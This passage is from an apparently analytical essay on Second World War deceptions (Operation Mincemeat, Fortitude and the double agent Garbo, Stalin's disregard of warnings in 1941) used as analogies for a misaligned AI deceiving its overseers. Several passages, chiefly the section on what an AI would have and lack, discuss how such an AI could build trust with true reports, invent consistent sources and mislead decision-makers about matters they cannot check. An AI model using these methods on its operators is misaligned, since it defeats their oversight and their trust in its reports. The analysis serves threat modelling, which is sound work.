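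Macintyre's *Operation Mincemeat* (2010) describes how the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, eventually got the letters. Its officers in Madrid asked their chief in Berlin, Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, to pressure the Spanish, and the head of Spain's security police took an interest. Spanish technicians wound each damp letter around a thin metal prong and drew it out of the envelope without breaking the seal. Lieutenant Colonel Ramón Pardo of the Spanish General Staff then took the letters to the German embassy. The Spaniards were doing a friendly government a favour and left Berlin to decide whether the letters were genuine.

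Pardo gave Wilhelm Leissner, the Abwehr chief in Madrid, one hour with the letters. Leissner had them photographed in the embassy basement, which left no time to test the paper or ink. He thought it odd and dangerous to put a codeword in the same letter as the possible destinations, but he considered the letters extremely important and sent them on.

His colleagues had strong personal reasons to want the letters to be genuine. In a passage from the book reprinted in *Nazi Intelligence Failure in 1943?* (Far Outliers, 2026), Macintyre writes that Adolf Clauss, the Abwehr's man in Huelva, had staked his reputation on the find. Karl-Erich Kühlenthal, the star of the Madrid station, had Jewish ancestry, so every success made him safer.

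On 9 May, Foreign Armies West issued its first memorandum on the find, which dealt with a single letter. The section said the letter was too short to show whether it was genuine or a deception, but judged it possibly genuine because it fitted the general situation and the section's own earlier warnings about Sardinia and Corsica. Although it had not decided whether the letter was real, the section advised commanders to act on it by increasing readiness in Sardinia and the ports of south-western Greece.

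Two days later the head of the section, Lieutenant Colonel Alexis Baron von Roenne, signed a fuller assessment for General Alfred Jodl, chief of the operations staff. It covered three letters and no longer expressed doubt. Von Roenne called the discovery "absolutely convincing proof of the reliability of the letters", though he knew about it only from the Madrid station, which had its account from Clauss. No German had examined the body, and a report on a second meeting with Pardo had not reached Berlin. Von Roenne's analysts considered the Abwehr inefficient and corrupt, and usually distrusted its reports unless firmer evidence supported them.

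Von Roenne thought hard about whether the British knew that the letters had leaked, because they might then change their plans. He decided that they probably didn't, since the Spaniards had put the letters back and an Abwehr officer had inspected the resealed envelopes. He also estimated that Germany had at least two or three weeks, because part of one British division named in the letters was still fighting in Tunisia and would need rest. His analysis was careful, but he assumed throughout that the letters were genuine.

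He also recommended that Germany pretend to reinforce Sicily, so that the British would think their secret was safe, and that as few people as possible learn of the find. The secrecy made sense if the letters were real, but it also reduced the number of Germans who might have spotted a flaw.

On 12 May the operations staff told Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, the German commander in Italy, that measures in Sardinia and the Peloponnese, in southern Greece, had priority over all others. The letters had led to a strategic order within twelve days of reaching a Spanish beach. The staff had good reason to welcome them because, as Bennett points out, the Allies could land at almost any point on the coast of German-held Europe, and every unit guarding the wrong beach was unavailable for the Eastern Front.

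Hitler doubted the find at first but was convinced by 12 May, according to Macintyre's *How Adolf Hitler was fooled by a trick* (2010). That day, the German ambassador in Madrid reported by telegram that a "wholly reliable source" had learned of the same plan from secret English documents. The source had picked up a slightly garbled version of the letters, which Spanish officials were passing around. An inattentive reader in Berlin could have mistaken the telegram for independent confirmation.

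### Evidence for Sicily

Benito Mussolini, the Italian leader, still expected the Allies to land in Sicily. Admiral Karl Dönitz, head of the German navy, noted on 14 May that Hitler disagreed and believed the captured British order confirmed the assumption that the attack would fall mainly on Sardinia and the Peloponnese. Mussolini had only his own judgement to weigh against what looked like the enemy's plans. Hitler also distrusted the Italians, and that month his staff began planning in case they changed sides. According to the National WWII Museum, much of Mussolini's own high command also expected Sardinia, because Sicily seemed too obvious.

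Better evidence came from German reconnaissance. By June the Germans knew a large landing was coming, but not where. In the first week of July, Kesselring's daily reports listed hospital ships and huge convoys at Gibraltar, landing craft in Tunisia and repeated attacks on Sicily's airfields. The report of 8 July noted that the bombers had spared some airfields near possible landing sites, and suggested the Allies might want them for an airborne landing. Much of this pointed to Sicily. But according to the letters, the Allies would stage a feint there, and a convincing feint would also involve bombing.

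At 4:30 p.m. on 9 July, German aircraft saw several convoys heading for Sicily. Just over two hours later, all troops on the island were on alert. The landings began that night. The sighting, 58 days after the order of 12 May, was the first evidence that the Germans could not easily explain away, and it gave them only a few hours' notice. Even then, Hitler apparently expected a major attack on Greece.

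The Germans partly corrected their mistake during the campaign by flying in paratroops from France and ferrying two more regiments to Sicily from the mainland. Their divisions in Greece were too far away to help on the beaches. Foreign Minister Joachim von Ribbentrop later ordered an investigation into whether the people who supplied the letters were in the enemy's pay, but it came too late to affect the landing.

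### How the British knew that the letters had worked

The Spanish returned the briefcase on 11 May. When the letters reached London, examiners found damage to the paper showing that someone had taken them out of their envelopes and put them back. The British now knew that someone had read the letters, but not whether the readers believed them.

Codebreakers at Bletchley Park deciphered a German radio message in which Jodl warned his commanders of large landings in both the eastern and western Mediterranean, and gave details of the bogus attack on Greece. Macintyre writes that Montagu read it on 12 May, while other accounts date it to 14 May. Either way, within two weeks of releasing the body, the British knew that the deception was working. A telegram told Churchill, who was in Washington, that the right people had believed the story and looked likely to act on it. About a week later, the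 codebreakers also read the order sending the 1st Panzer Division from France to Greece.

These messages made the operation much safer. If Jodl had dismissed the letters, the British would have had about eight weeks to try something else or reconsider the landing. Bacon's *Second World War Deception* lists such feedback among seven reasons Allied deceptions succeeded. Agent-5 has a similar advantage over the committee in *AI 2027*.

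### What the letters changed

The German redeployments look impressive. Macintyre writes that between March and July 1943 the number of German divisions in the Balkans rose from eight to 18, and the number defending Greece rose from one to eight. Greece is part of the Balkans, so the first increase probably includes the second. The Germans also moved torpedo boats from Sicily to the Aegean and laid three new minefields off Greece. In July, during the battle of Kursk in Russia, they put two armoured divisions on alert to go to the Balkans.

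But Macintyre's count starts in March, and the letters didn't reach Berlin until May, so they can't explain all of the increase. Hitler had long feared for the Balkans, which supplied his war industry with oil, copper, chrome and bauxite. He also wanted plans for holding the region if Italy surrendered, and holding it would have required German troops there even without the forged letters.

Mincemeat was part of Operation Barclay, a wider plan to make the Germans expect an attack in the eastern Mediterranean. The Allies invented a Twelfth Army of twelve divisions with a headquarters in Cairo. They placed dummy tanks in Syria, recruited Greek interpreters and collected Greek maps and currency. From late June, British agents and Greek resistance fighters carried out sabotage in Greece to suggest that a landing was near. A German analyst checking the letters could therefore find plenty of supporting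 evidence, but the Allies had created that too.

The orders of mid-May are the best evidence for the effect of the letters themselves. In February Foreign Armies West had put Sicily first and thought a landing in Greece unlikely until the Allies had defeated the air forces defending it. Three days after its first memorandum on the letters, the high command put Sardinia and the Peloponnese, the places the letters pointed to, ahead of everything else. Hitler also cited the letters when he rejected Mussolini's view. It is fair to credit them with the change in priorities and with at least some of the troops sent to southern Greece. Hitler's remark that the letters confirmed an existing assumption suggests that he needed little persuading about the Balkans.

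Germany reinforced Sicily despite the letters. It organised troops already on the island into one division and moved in another, the Hermann Göring Division, which finished arriving on 1 July, seven weeks after the order that gave other places priority. An official British despatch in The Gazette likewise records that two German divisions went to Sicily and one to Sardinia. Sicily, which the letters described as a decoy, thus ended up with twice as many German divisions as Sardinia, one of the supposed real targets. However, Kesselring's forces were far from ready, and some of their fortress troops were still on their way through Italy when the Allies landed.

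Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered. Denis Smyth, whose book Brian MacDowall reviews in *Deathly Deception* (2011), argues that the landing met little resistance and far fewer lives were lost because the Germans had moved forces elsewhere. The British had feared 10,000 casualties in the first week and suffered about a seventh of that, and they took the island in 38 days instead of the expected 90. Michael Howard, the official historian of British deception, called Mincemeat perhaps the most successful single deception of the war, but he thought that it and Barclay affected the Sicilian campaign less than Hitler's obsession with the Balkans did.

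Howard's judgement seems to fit the German evidence better. The Canadian study describes the Italian army on Sicily as poorly trained, short of supplies and low in morale, and Hitler refused to send the air support its commanders wanted. The Germans also held back a well-equipped armoured division because they feared another landing near Naples, and the letters did not cause that fear. Macintyre also connects Mincemeat with the end of the Kursk offensive, but Hitler would have had a reason to send troops to Italy after any successful landing there.

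### Whether von Roenne believed the letters

Macintyre suggests that von Roenne, the German analyst, may have known the letters were false and passed them on to his superiors to harm Hitler. If so, the British officers did not fool him, and he misled his superiors deliberately.

Von Roenne was a former banker and a devout Christian from an aristocratic family. He had made his name early in the war by predicting what the Allies would do. Hitler trusted him, but von Roenne detested Hitler. In October 1944 the Nazis hanged him for his links to the officers who had tried to kill Hitler that July, although he had taken no direct part in the plot. At his trial he said that Nazi racial policy was incompatible with his Christian values.

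The best evidence that von Roenne knew the letters were forged is his assessment of 11 May. He was a meticulous analyst and usually cautious about the Abwehr's reports, but he declared himself certain that the letters were genuine although nobody had checked the story of the body. He later accepted other Allied deceptions, and before the Normandy landings he reported 89 Allied divisions in Britain when there were 44. His mistakes in both operations helped the Allies, as deliberate sabotage would have. But the British were feeding false reports to his section both times, so an honest analyst could also have made mistakes that helped them.

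Other evidence suggests that von Roenne believed the letters. His section's memorandum of 9 May raised the possibility of deception, which a saboteur would have had little reason to suggest to Jodl. Unless it was written without him, the memorandum also weakens Macintyre's claim that von Roenne ruled out a trick from the outset. The fuller set of letters could have changed an honest analyst's mind two days later. Leissner, Jodl and eventually Hitler believed them too. CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies*, which discusses a history of Allied deception, calls von Roenne able and treats him as an example of deception and self-deception. The reviewer also sees no evidence that British deception planners made much use of the German conspirators against Hitler. So if von Roenne knew the letters were false, he had probably recognised the forgery on his own.

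Von Roenne's recommendations don't show whether he believed the letters. An honest analyst would have wanted secrecy to protect a valuable find, and a saboteur would have wanted it to keep sceptics away. Pretending to reinforce Sicily would also have suited either man. Macintyre says only that it is "quite possible" that von Roenne never believed the letters. Macintyre has evidence of a motive and a suspicious document, but no confession or witness. Von Roenne may also have been unsure whether the letters were genuine and not tried hard to find out because he hated the regime.

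If he knew, Mincemeat is weaker evidence that a good forgery can fool a country's best analysts, and stronger evidence of what one disloyal adviser can do. The British would still have fooled Jodl and Hitler, but only with the help of a man whose job was to protect them from deception. Jodl could hardly have told the difference, since either way he would have received the same confident report from an analyst with a good record. As with the AI adviser in Rushing's example, that record was little evidence of his loyalty.

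## Operation Fortitude, 1944: keeping German reserves away from Normandy

By the end of 1943 the Germans knew that the Allies would invade western Europe from Britain the following year, but not where or when. At a conference in Tehran that November, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed to cover the invasion with a deception plan called Bodyguard. It grew into about 35 operations, which threatened the Germans from Norway to the Balkans to make them spread their forces thinly. Fortitude was the most elaborate of these. Its northern half faked preparations for an invasion of Norway, and its southern half protected the real landing in Normandy.

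Operation Mincemeat only had to deceive the Germans until the Allies were ashore in Sicily, but Fortitude had to keep deceiving them after the landing. Balkoski (2014), in *A Bodyguard of Lies*, lists three aims from the invasion plan: to make the Germans expect the main assault in or east of the Pas-de-Calais, the part of France closest to England; to keep them unsure of the date; and, after the landing, to hold as many German forces as possible in or east of the Pas-de-Calais "for at least fourteen days".

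The delay mattered because the Germans could reinforce Normandy by rail and road faster than the Allies, who had to bring their troops and supplies by sea. HistoryNet reports an Allied estimate that the Germans could gather 31 divisions there within a month, nine of them armoured, if they recognised the main assault and moved at once.

The Allies could not hide the invasion fleet once it arrived, so their cover story had to explain it. The story was that the Normandy landings were a diversion, meant to draw German reserves away from the Pas-de-Calais before the main attack there. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, writes that the planners set this fictional attack for 45 days after the Normandy landings. Anyone who believed the story would think that sending reserves to Normandy was what the Allies wanted.

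### Hitler and the armoured reserve

Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt commanded the German forces in the west. According to an official British despatch in The Gazette, Field Marshal Erwin Rommel's army group held the coast under him, with the Seventh Army in Normandy and Brittany and the Fifteenth Army in the Pas-de-Calais and Flanders. The two men disagreed about where to keep the armoured divisions. Rommel wanted them near the beaches because he expected Allied aircraft to stop them moving by day. Rundstedt wanted a large reserve further back that could strike once he knew where the Allies had landed.

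The National WWII Museum's *The Reception* describes a compromise that gave each army group three armoured divisions and put four more in a central reserve, which only the high command, in practice Hitler, could release. If the Allies deceived Hitler, they could hold back the reserve whatever Rundstedt and Rommel thought. The same arrangement would have hurt the Allies badly if Hitler had guessed right.

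At 4:45 a.m. on 6 June, the day of the landing, Rundstedt's chief of staff asked General Jodl for permission to use the reserve if necessary, and did not get it. Army Headquarters Historical Section's *The Campaign in North-West Europe* (1986), a preliminary Canadian study based mainly on German war diaries, also quotes a general on Jodl's staff who recalled that at noon they still saw no sign of a major strategic operation. Fortitude was only part of the reason, because the Germans also had very little information that morning. Air attacks had put an important radar station out of action weeks earlier, and the navy had judged the weather too bad for its patrol boats. Donovan (2002), in *Strategic Deception*, writes that Hitler refused several more requests for reinforcements that day and afterwards because he took the landing for the diversion he had been expecting.

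### Garbo

Britain's Security Service, MI5, turned some of the first German spies in the country into double agents. Because the Germans told each new spy to contact one already in place, the newcomers reported straight to people working for MI5. Tavares writes that by August 1940 every German agent in England was under British control. The Twenty Committee decided which true facts these agents could give away to earn German trust.

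The most valuable of them was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who loathed Nazism. He offered his services to the British three times in 1941, and they turned him away each time. He then persuaded the Germans to send him to England as a spy, but went to Lisbon instead and made up his reports using a guidebook and library magazines. MI5's *Agent GARBO* quotes his claim that men in Glasgow "would do anything for a litre of wine", which the Germans apparently didn't question. They also prepared to attack a convoy from Liverpool to Malta that he had invented in one of his reports.

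Pujol reached London in April 1942. MI5 gave him the codename Garbo and paired him with a Spanish-speaking officer, Tomás Harris. Together they invented 27 sub-agents, including an indiscreet American sergeant and a Welsh nationalist who led a group of fascists in Swansea. They wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words, but from August 1943 they mostly used radio. Garbo and his German controllers in Madrid exchanged more than 500 messages between January 1944 and the landing.

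Garbo earned trust with reports that were true but useless. In November 1942 he wrote that troopships had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage, on their way to the landings in North Africa. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 made sure it arrived too late for the Germans to act on it. They replied, "we are sorry they arrived too late but your last reports were magnificent". Rushing's imaginary AI adviser also builds trust by telling the truth, though its advice has to be useful. If a report turned out to be false, Garbo could protect his reputation by blaming one of his sub-agents.

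### An invented army group

Garbo's reports supported a larger story that the First United States Army Group was in Kent and Essex, ready to cross to the Pas-de-Calais. Its commander was General George Patton, whom the Germans considered the best Allied general. MI5 says the group's eleven divisions did not exist, but the eleven that Donovan lists were real American and Canadian divisions with a false mission. Other accounts add imaginary formations, such as a Fourteenth US Army.

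Several channels carried this story. Brutus, a Polish air force officer and double agent, claimed to be a liaison officer at Patton's headquarters. In late April 1944 Garbo reported that two American divisions had moved to the Dover area, and Brutus confirmed it a few days later, although one division was still in Wales and the other in Wiltshire. From 24 April a small team imitated the radio traffic of an army group of more than 150,000 men. Some of the messages came from Canadian signallers in tunnels under Dover Castle, according to English Heritage's *D-Day's Bodyguard*. Dummy landing craft lay in the harbours in case a German aircraft got through. A German analyst could compare spies' reports, radio intercepts and photographs and find that they agreed, but they all came from the same source in London.

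A German general also unknowingly helped spread the false story. Hans Cramer, a prisoner of war in failing health, was being sent home with the help of the Swedish Red Cross. Donovan describes how his escorts drove him through the real invasion force in south-central England and let him think he was in the south-east. He couldn't check, because the British had taken down the road signs in 1940. He dined with Patton and heard other guests mention the Pas-de-Calais. When he got back, he told Hitler what he had seen and heard. He honestly described real tanks and aircraft and was wrong only about their location.

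These reports made the Allied forces look much larger than they were.

| Date | German estimate of Allied divisions | True number | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1944 | 55 | 37 | Tavares |
| May 1944 | 79 | 52 | Tavares |
| 1 June 1944 | 89 | 47 | HistoryNet |
| Around the landing | up to 90 | 44 | Tavares |

The figures for the actual number of divisions are somewhat inconsistent, probably because they count different things, but by June the Germans believed there were about twice as many as existed. Around eight landed on the first day, which left more than 80 in Britain by the German figures, when there were really about 36.

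The Germans' overestimate of Allied shipping may have mattered even more. According to HistoryNet, they believed General Eisenhower, the Allied commander, had enough landing craft to put 20 divisions ashore in the first wave, when he could probably land no more than five. If they had known the true figure, they would have had little reason to fear a second large landing, however many soldiers were still in Britain.

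The Allies may not have caused all of the overestimate. *Bodyguard of Lies by Anthony Cave Brown* (Bowen, 1996) repeats, with some doubt, a story about von Roenne, the head of Foreign Armies West, whose loyalty remains uncertain. In the story, a rival intelligence service was halving his estimates before passing them on, so he doubled them in advance, and then the rival stopped halving them.

### The message of 9 June

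Eisenhower allowed Garbo to warn the Germans of the invasion a few hours before it began, too late for them to move troops but early enough to improve Garbo's standing with them. On 5 June Garbo told Madrid to listen at three the next morning for urgent news. The German radio operator missed the appointment, so the warning reached Madrid late. Garbo complained to his German controllers, "I cannot accept excuses or negligence." This probably helped him, since the Germans could only blame themselves for the delay.

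Early on 9 June he sent the most important message of his career. Historians quoted in Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* put its length at 122 minutes, long enough that a real spy would have been in danger of the British tracing his signal. The Abwehr doesn't seem to have wondered why nobody caught him.

Garbo said he had consulted his agents and concluded that the landing was "diversionary in character". He argued from what the Germans already believed: Patton's army group had not moved, the Allies had used only a small part of their divisions and landing craft, and their aircraft were still bombing the Pas-de-Calais. His conclusion was reasonable given the false order of battle that he and others had spent months supplying.

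Madrid forwarded the message to Berlin, and by ten that evening Jodl had given Hitler a copy. By 7:30 the next morning, about 31 hours after Garbo began transmitting, Hitler had cancelled the movement of reinforcements to Normandy, which stopped the 1st SS Panzer Division. According to HistoryNet, the order held back two armoured divisions.

The timing suggests that the message influenced Hitler, but he had other reasons to believe it. Ten days earlier he had told the Japanese ambassador, Hiroshi Oshima, that the Allies might make a feint against Normandy before attacking the Pas-de-Calais. Two reports from Stockholm arrived around the same time as Garbo's. One came from Karl Heinz Kraemer, a German agent whom MI5 did not control, who had reached the same conclusion through Swedish military friends. The other predicted attacks on Norway and Denmark.

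Tavares treats the Stockholm reports as independent confirmation. Kraemer's reports may not have been independent, because, according to Donovan, the British were secretly feeding information to a Swedish intelligence officer who was in contact with a German spy in Stockholm. Neither Tavares nor Donovan says whether that spy was Kraemer.

Andrew's *MI5 in World War II* says that four weeks after the landing, MI5 told Churchill that the Germans had intended to move divisions from the Pas-de-Calais to Normandy, but had stopped them, recalled them or decided not to send them because of the possible threat to the Pas-de-Calais. MI5 was reporting its own success, but German records also show that the Germans did fear another landing.

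### Seven weeks instead of two

The planners had asked for German reserves to be kept away from Normandy for fourteen days. Rommel had argued before the invasion that the Allies would land there, because the coast was barely fortified. But on 19 June, the thirteenth day after the landing, he was still worried about a second landing further north, as the deception intended.

According to MI5, Rundstedt at first overruled Rommel's proposal to bring divisions from the Pas-de-Calais. But by 20 June, in Donovan's account, Rundstedt had decided that Normandy was the main Allied effort and asked for most of the Fifteenth Army's divisions. The high command refused. On 8 July Hitler told his commanders that the enemy would probably attempt a second landing in that army's sector, "in spite of the attendant risks".

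The Fifteenth Army's infantry began moving to Normandy only on 27 July, according to the Army Headquarters Historical Section. That was 51 days after the landing and nearly seven weeks after Hitler's order of 10 June. MI5's claim that the Germans kept 21 divisions in the Pas-de-Calais throughout July and August therefore seems to overstate Garbo's effect. But the infantry still moved too late. American forces broke through at Avranches, at the other end of the front, four days after it began moving.

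The deception's timetable may have helped to end it. The imaginary attack was due on 21 July, 45 days after the real one, and according to an Allied intelligence summary of 10 July, the Germans expected it in the second half of the month. By 21 July they thought it less likely. They also had more ordinary reasons for doubt. On 20 July Field Marshal von Kluge, Rundstedt's successor, had reviewed the campaign and found too many troops on quiet fronts and too few in Normandy.

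The Germans still trusted Garbo after they corrected their view of Allied plans. On 29 July, two days after they began moving the troops he had helped to keep in place, they told him that he had won the Iron Cross. His controller still believed in him when they met after the war.

### Why nobody exposed the story

Many people could have contradicted the Fortitude story. Allied soldiers knew where their own divisions were, and one American officer said in the bar at Claridge's Hotel in London that the invasion would come before 15 June. Eisenhower demoted him and sent him home. But hardly anyone who knew the truth had a way to reach Berlin. The British removed civilians from the coastal and training areas and, on 17 April, stopped foreign diplomats from sending privileged messages abroad. The ban gave Hitler a clue to the invasion's timing, and he remarked in early May that the English could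 keep up such measures for only six to eight weeks.

Decrypted German messages showed that no undiscovered German agents were working in Britain, according to The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies British Intelligence and D Day*. Garbo's network sent so much information that the Germans in Spain stopped trying to send other spies.

The British agents themselves were a greater danger. One of them, codenamed Treasure, threatened to give the system away. She could do so by adding a small error to a message, an agreed signal that the Germans shouldn't trust it. The National WWII Museum writes that MI5 took a calculated risk that she wouldn't, and she didn't. If she had, the Germans might have started to doubt the other agents.

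German aircraft could have found the real invasion force, but Allied fighters kept most of them away. In late May, Rommel noticed that German aircraft sometimes got through over south-eastern England but met fierce resistance over the south. This was an excellent clue, because the Allies could not control what the Germans photographed without revealing which area they cared about most. Rommel asked for three armoured divisions and a rocket-launcher brigade to be ready behind Normandy, but Rundstedt and Hitler still preferred the Pas-de-Calais.

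Finally, the British could see which parts of the story were working, as they had after releasing the Mincemeat letters, but this time they had months to use what they learned. When German messages showed doubt about a report, Garbo could disown it, and when the Germans believed one, other agents could add to it. For example, after codebreakers found that the Germans already believed there was a full British army in Scotland with an American corps attached, Garbo's agents reported such a force.

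The decrypts also brought bad news. According to a summary for Eisenhower on 29 May, the Germans seemed to regard the coast between Le Havre and Cherbourg as "a likely, and perhaps even the main, point of assault". One armoured division had moved to Caen, near a British landing beach, and troops trained to fight paratroopers had moved to the places where American paratroopers would land. Eisenhower's air commander wanted to cancel the drops, but Eisenhower refused. The deceivers had only a week before the landings to correct the Germans' impression.

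### How much difference the deception made

These troop movements show that the Germans were never sure about the Pas-de-Calais. On 5 June, the day before the landing, a German intelligence brief named the whole front "between the Scheldt and Normandy", from the Netherlands to the actual landing beaches, as the most probable place of attack. The Allies had not given the Germans a firm belief in one location, but they had kept Normandy from seeming the obvious target.

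Historians disagree about how much credit Fortitude deserves. *British Double Agents and Operation Fortitude* (Maxmin, 2016) summarises the historian Mary Barbier's case that Fortitude had minimal effect. The Germans had expected a landing at the Pas-de-Calais before Fortitude began. She attributes the weak defences in Normandy to quarrels among German generals and their lack of an effective response to Allied air superiority, and she believes the invasion would have succeeded without any deception. Macintyre, Michael Howard and Maxmin consider Fortitude vital. Howard's opinion carries some weight because he was sceptical about the effect of Mincemeat. Bowen thinks that without the deception the Allies would have lost many more men and probably taken longer, but that calling it decisive may be an exaggeration.

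Barbier's argument is persuasive for the landing itself. Bad weather had made the Germans less watchful, and they could hardly have used the reserve properly while they argued about where it belonged. Her argument is weaker for the following weeks. Allied bombing of roads and railways, along with sabotage by special forces and the French resistance, can explain why divisions ordered to Normandy arrived late, but not why most of the Fifteenth Army's infantry had no such orders until the end of July. German war diaries suggest the reason was that the Germans expected a second landing.

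German caution is harder to separate from the deception, because a careful commander might have guarded the Pas-de-Calais, the shortest route to Germany, without any false reports. The area also held launching sites for the V-1 flying bombs, which began hitting London on the night of 12 June. Caution alone could plausibly have kept the infantry there for the two weeks the planners wanted. It seems less likely to have kept them there for seven, while the German armies in Normandy were running short of men, unless the Germans also thought that Patton had an army ready to land. Fortitude was probably responsible for much of the extra delay.

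The claims for the northern half of the operation are weaker. Donovan credits it with tying up 27 divisions in Norway and Denmark, but Hitler had long been obsessed with holding Scandinavia. Tavares adds that the German radio units in Norway had moved to Finland to listen to the Russians, so no one was listening to some of the fake signals from Scotland.

The secrecy also hurt the Allies. *Staff Development, Deception Operations, and Force Projection* (Grinde, 2015) reports that they withheld information from their own corps and divisions until the last days before the assault. Many units then had to fight through countryside they had not prepared for, including Normandy's thick hedgerows.

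### What an AI would have, and what it would lack

The British could use the powers of a state to protect their deception. They could arrest a spy, close a stretch of coast or shoot down a reconnaissance aircraft, and Germany could not send an inspector to Kent. A misaligned AI in a laboratory has no such protection. Its operators can read its logs, question separate copies of it, as the researchers do in the second ending of *AI 2027*, or ask colleagues who don't rely on it. The British also had two years to build Garbo's reputation before they needed him for the invasion. A laboratory may replace its model before the model has built a comparable reputation, though officials might transfer their trust to the next one.

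In other ways, an AI could be better placed than the British were. The British needed codebreakers to find out what the Germans believed, and Garbo's message had to pass through Madrid, Berlin and Jodl's office, where anyone could have doubted it or failed to pass it on. An assistant like the one Rushing describes would need neither codebreakers nor intermediaries. It could also keep far more imaginary informants consistent than the 27 that Garbo and Harris managed, without depending on a human accomplice like Treasure.

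These advantages would help less if the decision-makers could check the claim themselves. Fortitude misled Hitler about forces in Britain, where he could not go to count them. If a laboratory director could send an engineer to inspect a server, an AI would have more trouble convincing him that the server was empty than that a foreign rival was about to overtake him. The hostile AIs in *AI 2027* likewise lie to their own countries' militaries about a foreign rival.

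## Stalin in 1941: warnings that arrived and were not believed

In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact. For almost two years afterwards, Joseph Stalin supplied Hitler with grain and oil in exchange for machine tools and weapons. Germany's conquest of France in the summer of 1940 freed its army to turn east, and on 18 December Hitler signed the directive for Operation Barbarossa, the invasion of the Soviet Union. About three million German soldiers attacked on 22 June 1941. They surrounded hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops, and German aircraft destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground.

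The Germans could not hide an army of that size, so they needed a harmless explanation for it. Only Stalin had to accept the explanation, because Soviet generals could not man the border defences without his permission.

### What Germany wanted Stalin to believe

One German cover story was that the troops were preparing to invade England from the east, where British bombers couldn't reach them and the British would be less likely to notice the preparations.

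A more useful story was that Hitler was massing troops to frighten Stalin and would issue an ultimatum before using them. The historian Stephen Kotkin writes in *When Stalin Faced Hitler* (Anixneuseis) that Stalin apparently expected Germany to demand Ukraine, the oil fields of the Caucasus and passage for its troops to the Near East. Any report of German tanks fitted this story, since Germany would need real tanks to make the threat convincing. The story also gave Stalin a reason to wait, because he expected to gain time by negotiating over the ultimatum.

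The Germans spread these stories where Soviet spies would pick them up. Orests Berlings, a Latvian journalist in Berlin, reported to Soviet state security while working for the Germans. Honest spies also heard officials repeat the rumours and passed them on along with accurate reports about troops. In *Roundtable XX-30* (Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Kotkin's biography of Stalin, Cynthia Roberts adds that the Germans claimed Hitler or his high command thought a two-front war would be suicidal. Hitler actually hoped to defeat the Soviet Union before the United States could join Britain. Stalin had no agent close enough to Hitler to find this out.

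The German ambassador in Moscow, Friedrich Werner von der Schulenburg, misled Stalin without meaning to. He opposed the war and tried to arrange a meeting between Hitler and Stalin, which made negotiations look likely. Anderson (2000), in a review of Gabriel Gorodetsky's book *Grand Delusion*, notes that the ambassador's efforts fitted well with the official disinformation.

Hitler may also have lied to Stalin directly. David Murphy, a retired CIA officer, found two secret letters from Hitler to Stalin in published Russian sources and reprints them in *What Stalin Knew*. In them, Hitler uses the story about Britain to explain the troops in the east and promises "on my honor as a head of state" not to attack. Steury (2006), reviewing the book, accepts that some people may question whether the letters are genuine but thinks they are difficult to dismiss out of hand. HistoryNet's reviewer is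 more doubtful. A forger would have had a motive, since the letters make Stalin's mistake look more excusable. The case for German deception doesn't depend on the letters, because the same stories reached Moscow in other ways.

### The warnings

By one count that Steury cites, Stalin received 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. These are some of the most important.

| Date | Source | Warning | What happened to it |
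|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 1940 | Soviet military intelligence in Berlin | Hitler had signed a directive for war | Stalin kept to the pact |
| April 1941 | Winston Churchill | German armour had begun moving to southern Poland | Stalin suspected a British trick |
| May | Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo | Germany would attack around 20–22 June | Stalin ridiculed him |
| 16–17 June | State security's informant in Berlin | Germany had finished preparing to attack | Stalin called the informant a source of disinformation |
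| 10–19 June | Soviet border troops | Foreign aircraft were crossing the frontier | Stalin still forbade Soviet aircraft to fly near the border |
| By 21 June | The Soviet ambassador in Berlin | An invasion was imminent | Stalin thought the Germans had fooled him |
| 21 June, evening | German deserters | Germany would attack within hours | Stalin suspected a provocation, then approved a limited alert |

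Churchill's message, written on 3 April, was less clear than he later made it sound. It described the movement of three armoured divisions but did not say that Germany would invade. The British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, did not want to pass it on and delivered it only on 19 April. Churchill attributed the information to a trusted agent, although it came from decoded German messages. HistClo's *Allied Ultra and Magic Warnings to Stalin on Barbarossa* describes other British leaks, routed through Switzerland and Eastern Europe, also to protect the codebreakers. This secrecy was sensible, but it kept Stalin from learning how good the evidence was.

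Sorge had access to secret German plans through the embassy in Tokyo. According to Global Village Space, he reported on 19 May that nine armies with 150 divisions would attack, and warned that no ultimatum would come first. That warning would have contradicted the German story on its most important point. These precise predictions come from a later retelling, so they need some caution. However, Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a list of Russian archive documents, includes a telegram from Tokyo on 20 June about the inevitability of war. It also lists a telegram of 4 June in which the Soviet envoy in Hungary passed on a Slovak diplomat's account of German preparations.

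The mid-June warning came from an informant in German air force headquarters. *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*, a memoir by Fitin (2015), who headed state security's foreign intelligence, describes the message from Berlin as one of several warnings from agents across Europe. Stalin wrote on the report, using an obscenity, that state security could send its informant to his mother. The New York Times review of Murphy's book, which jazzeum reposted in the forum thread *What Stalin Knew*, also mentions the expletive. Stalin had therefore received the report and answered it.

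Kotkin writes that newspapers all over the world also predicted war on their front pages. Stalin took the headlines for planted provocations, because he used the Soviet press that way himself. Accurate warnings from many independent sources had reached him, but he did not believe the sources were independent.

### The evening of 21 June

On the day before the invasion, staff at the German embassy in Moscow were leaving with their oil paintings, antique rugs and silver. At the border, the Germans were removing barbed wire and Soviet troops could hear engines. At 7 p.m. Gerhard Kegel, a Soviet spy in the embassy, slipped out to report that his colleagues expected war that night. A courier brought the news to Stalin an hour later. Stalin then dismissed most of the officials in his office without making a significant decision.

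General Georgy Zhukov telephoned to say that another German soldier had crossed the border and was warning of an attack within hours. BooksDirect's description of *Codeword Barbarossa* names Alfred Liskov as one of that day's deserters. Stalin asked Zhukov and Marshal Semyon Timoshenko whether German generals had sent the soldier to provoke a conflict. Timoshenko answered that the soldier was telling the truth. He and Zhukov had brought a draft order.

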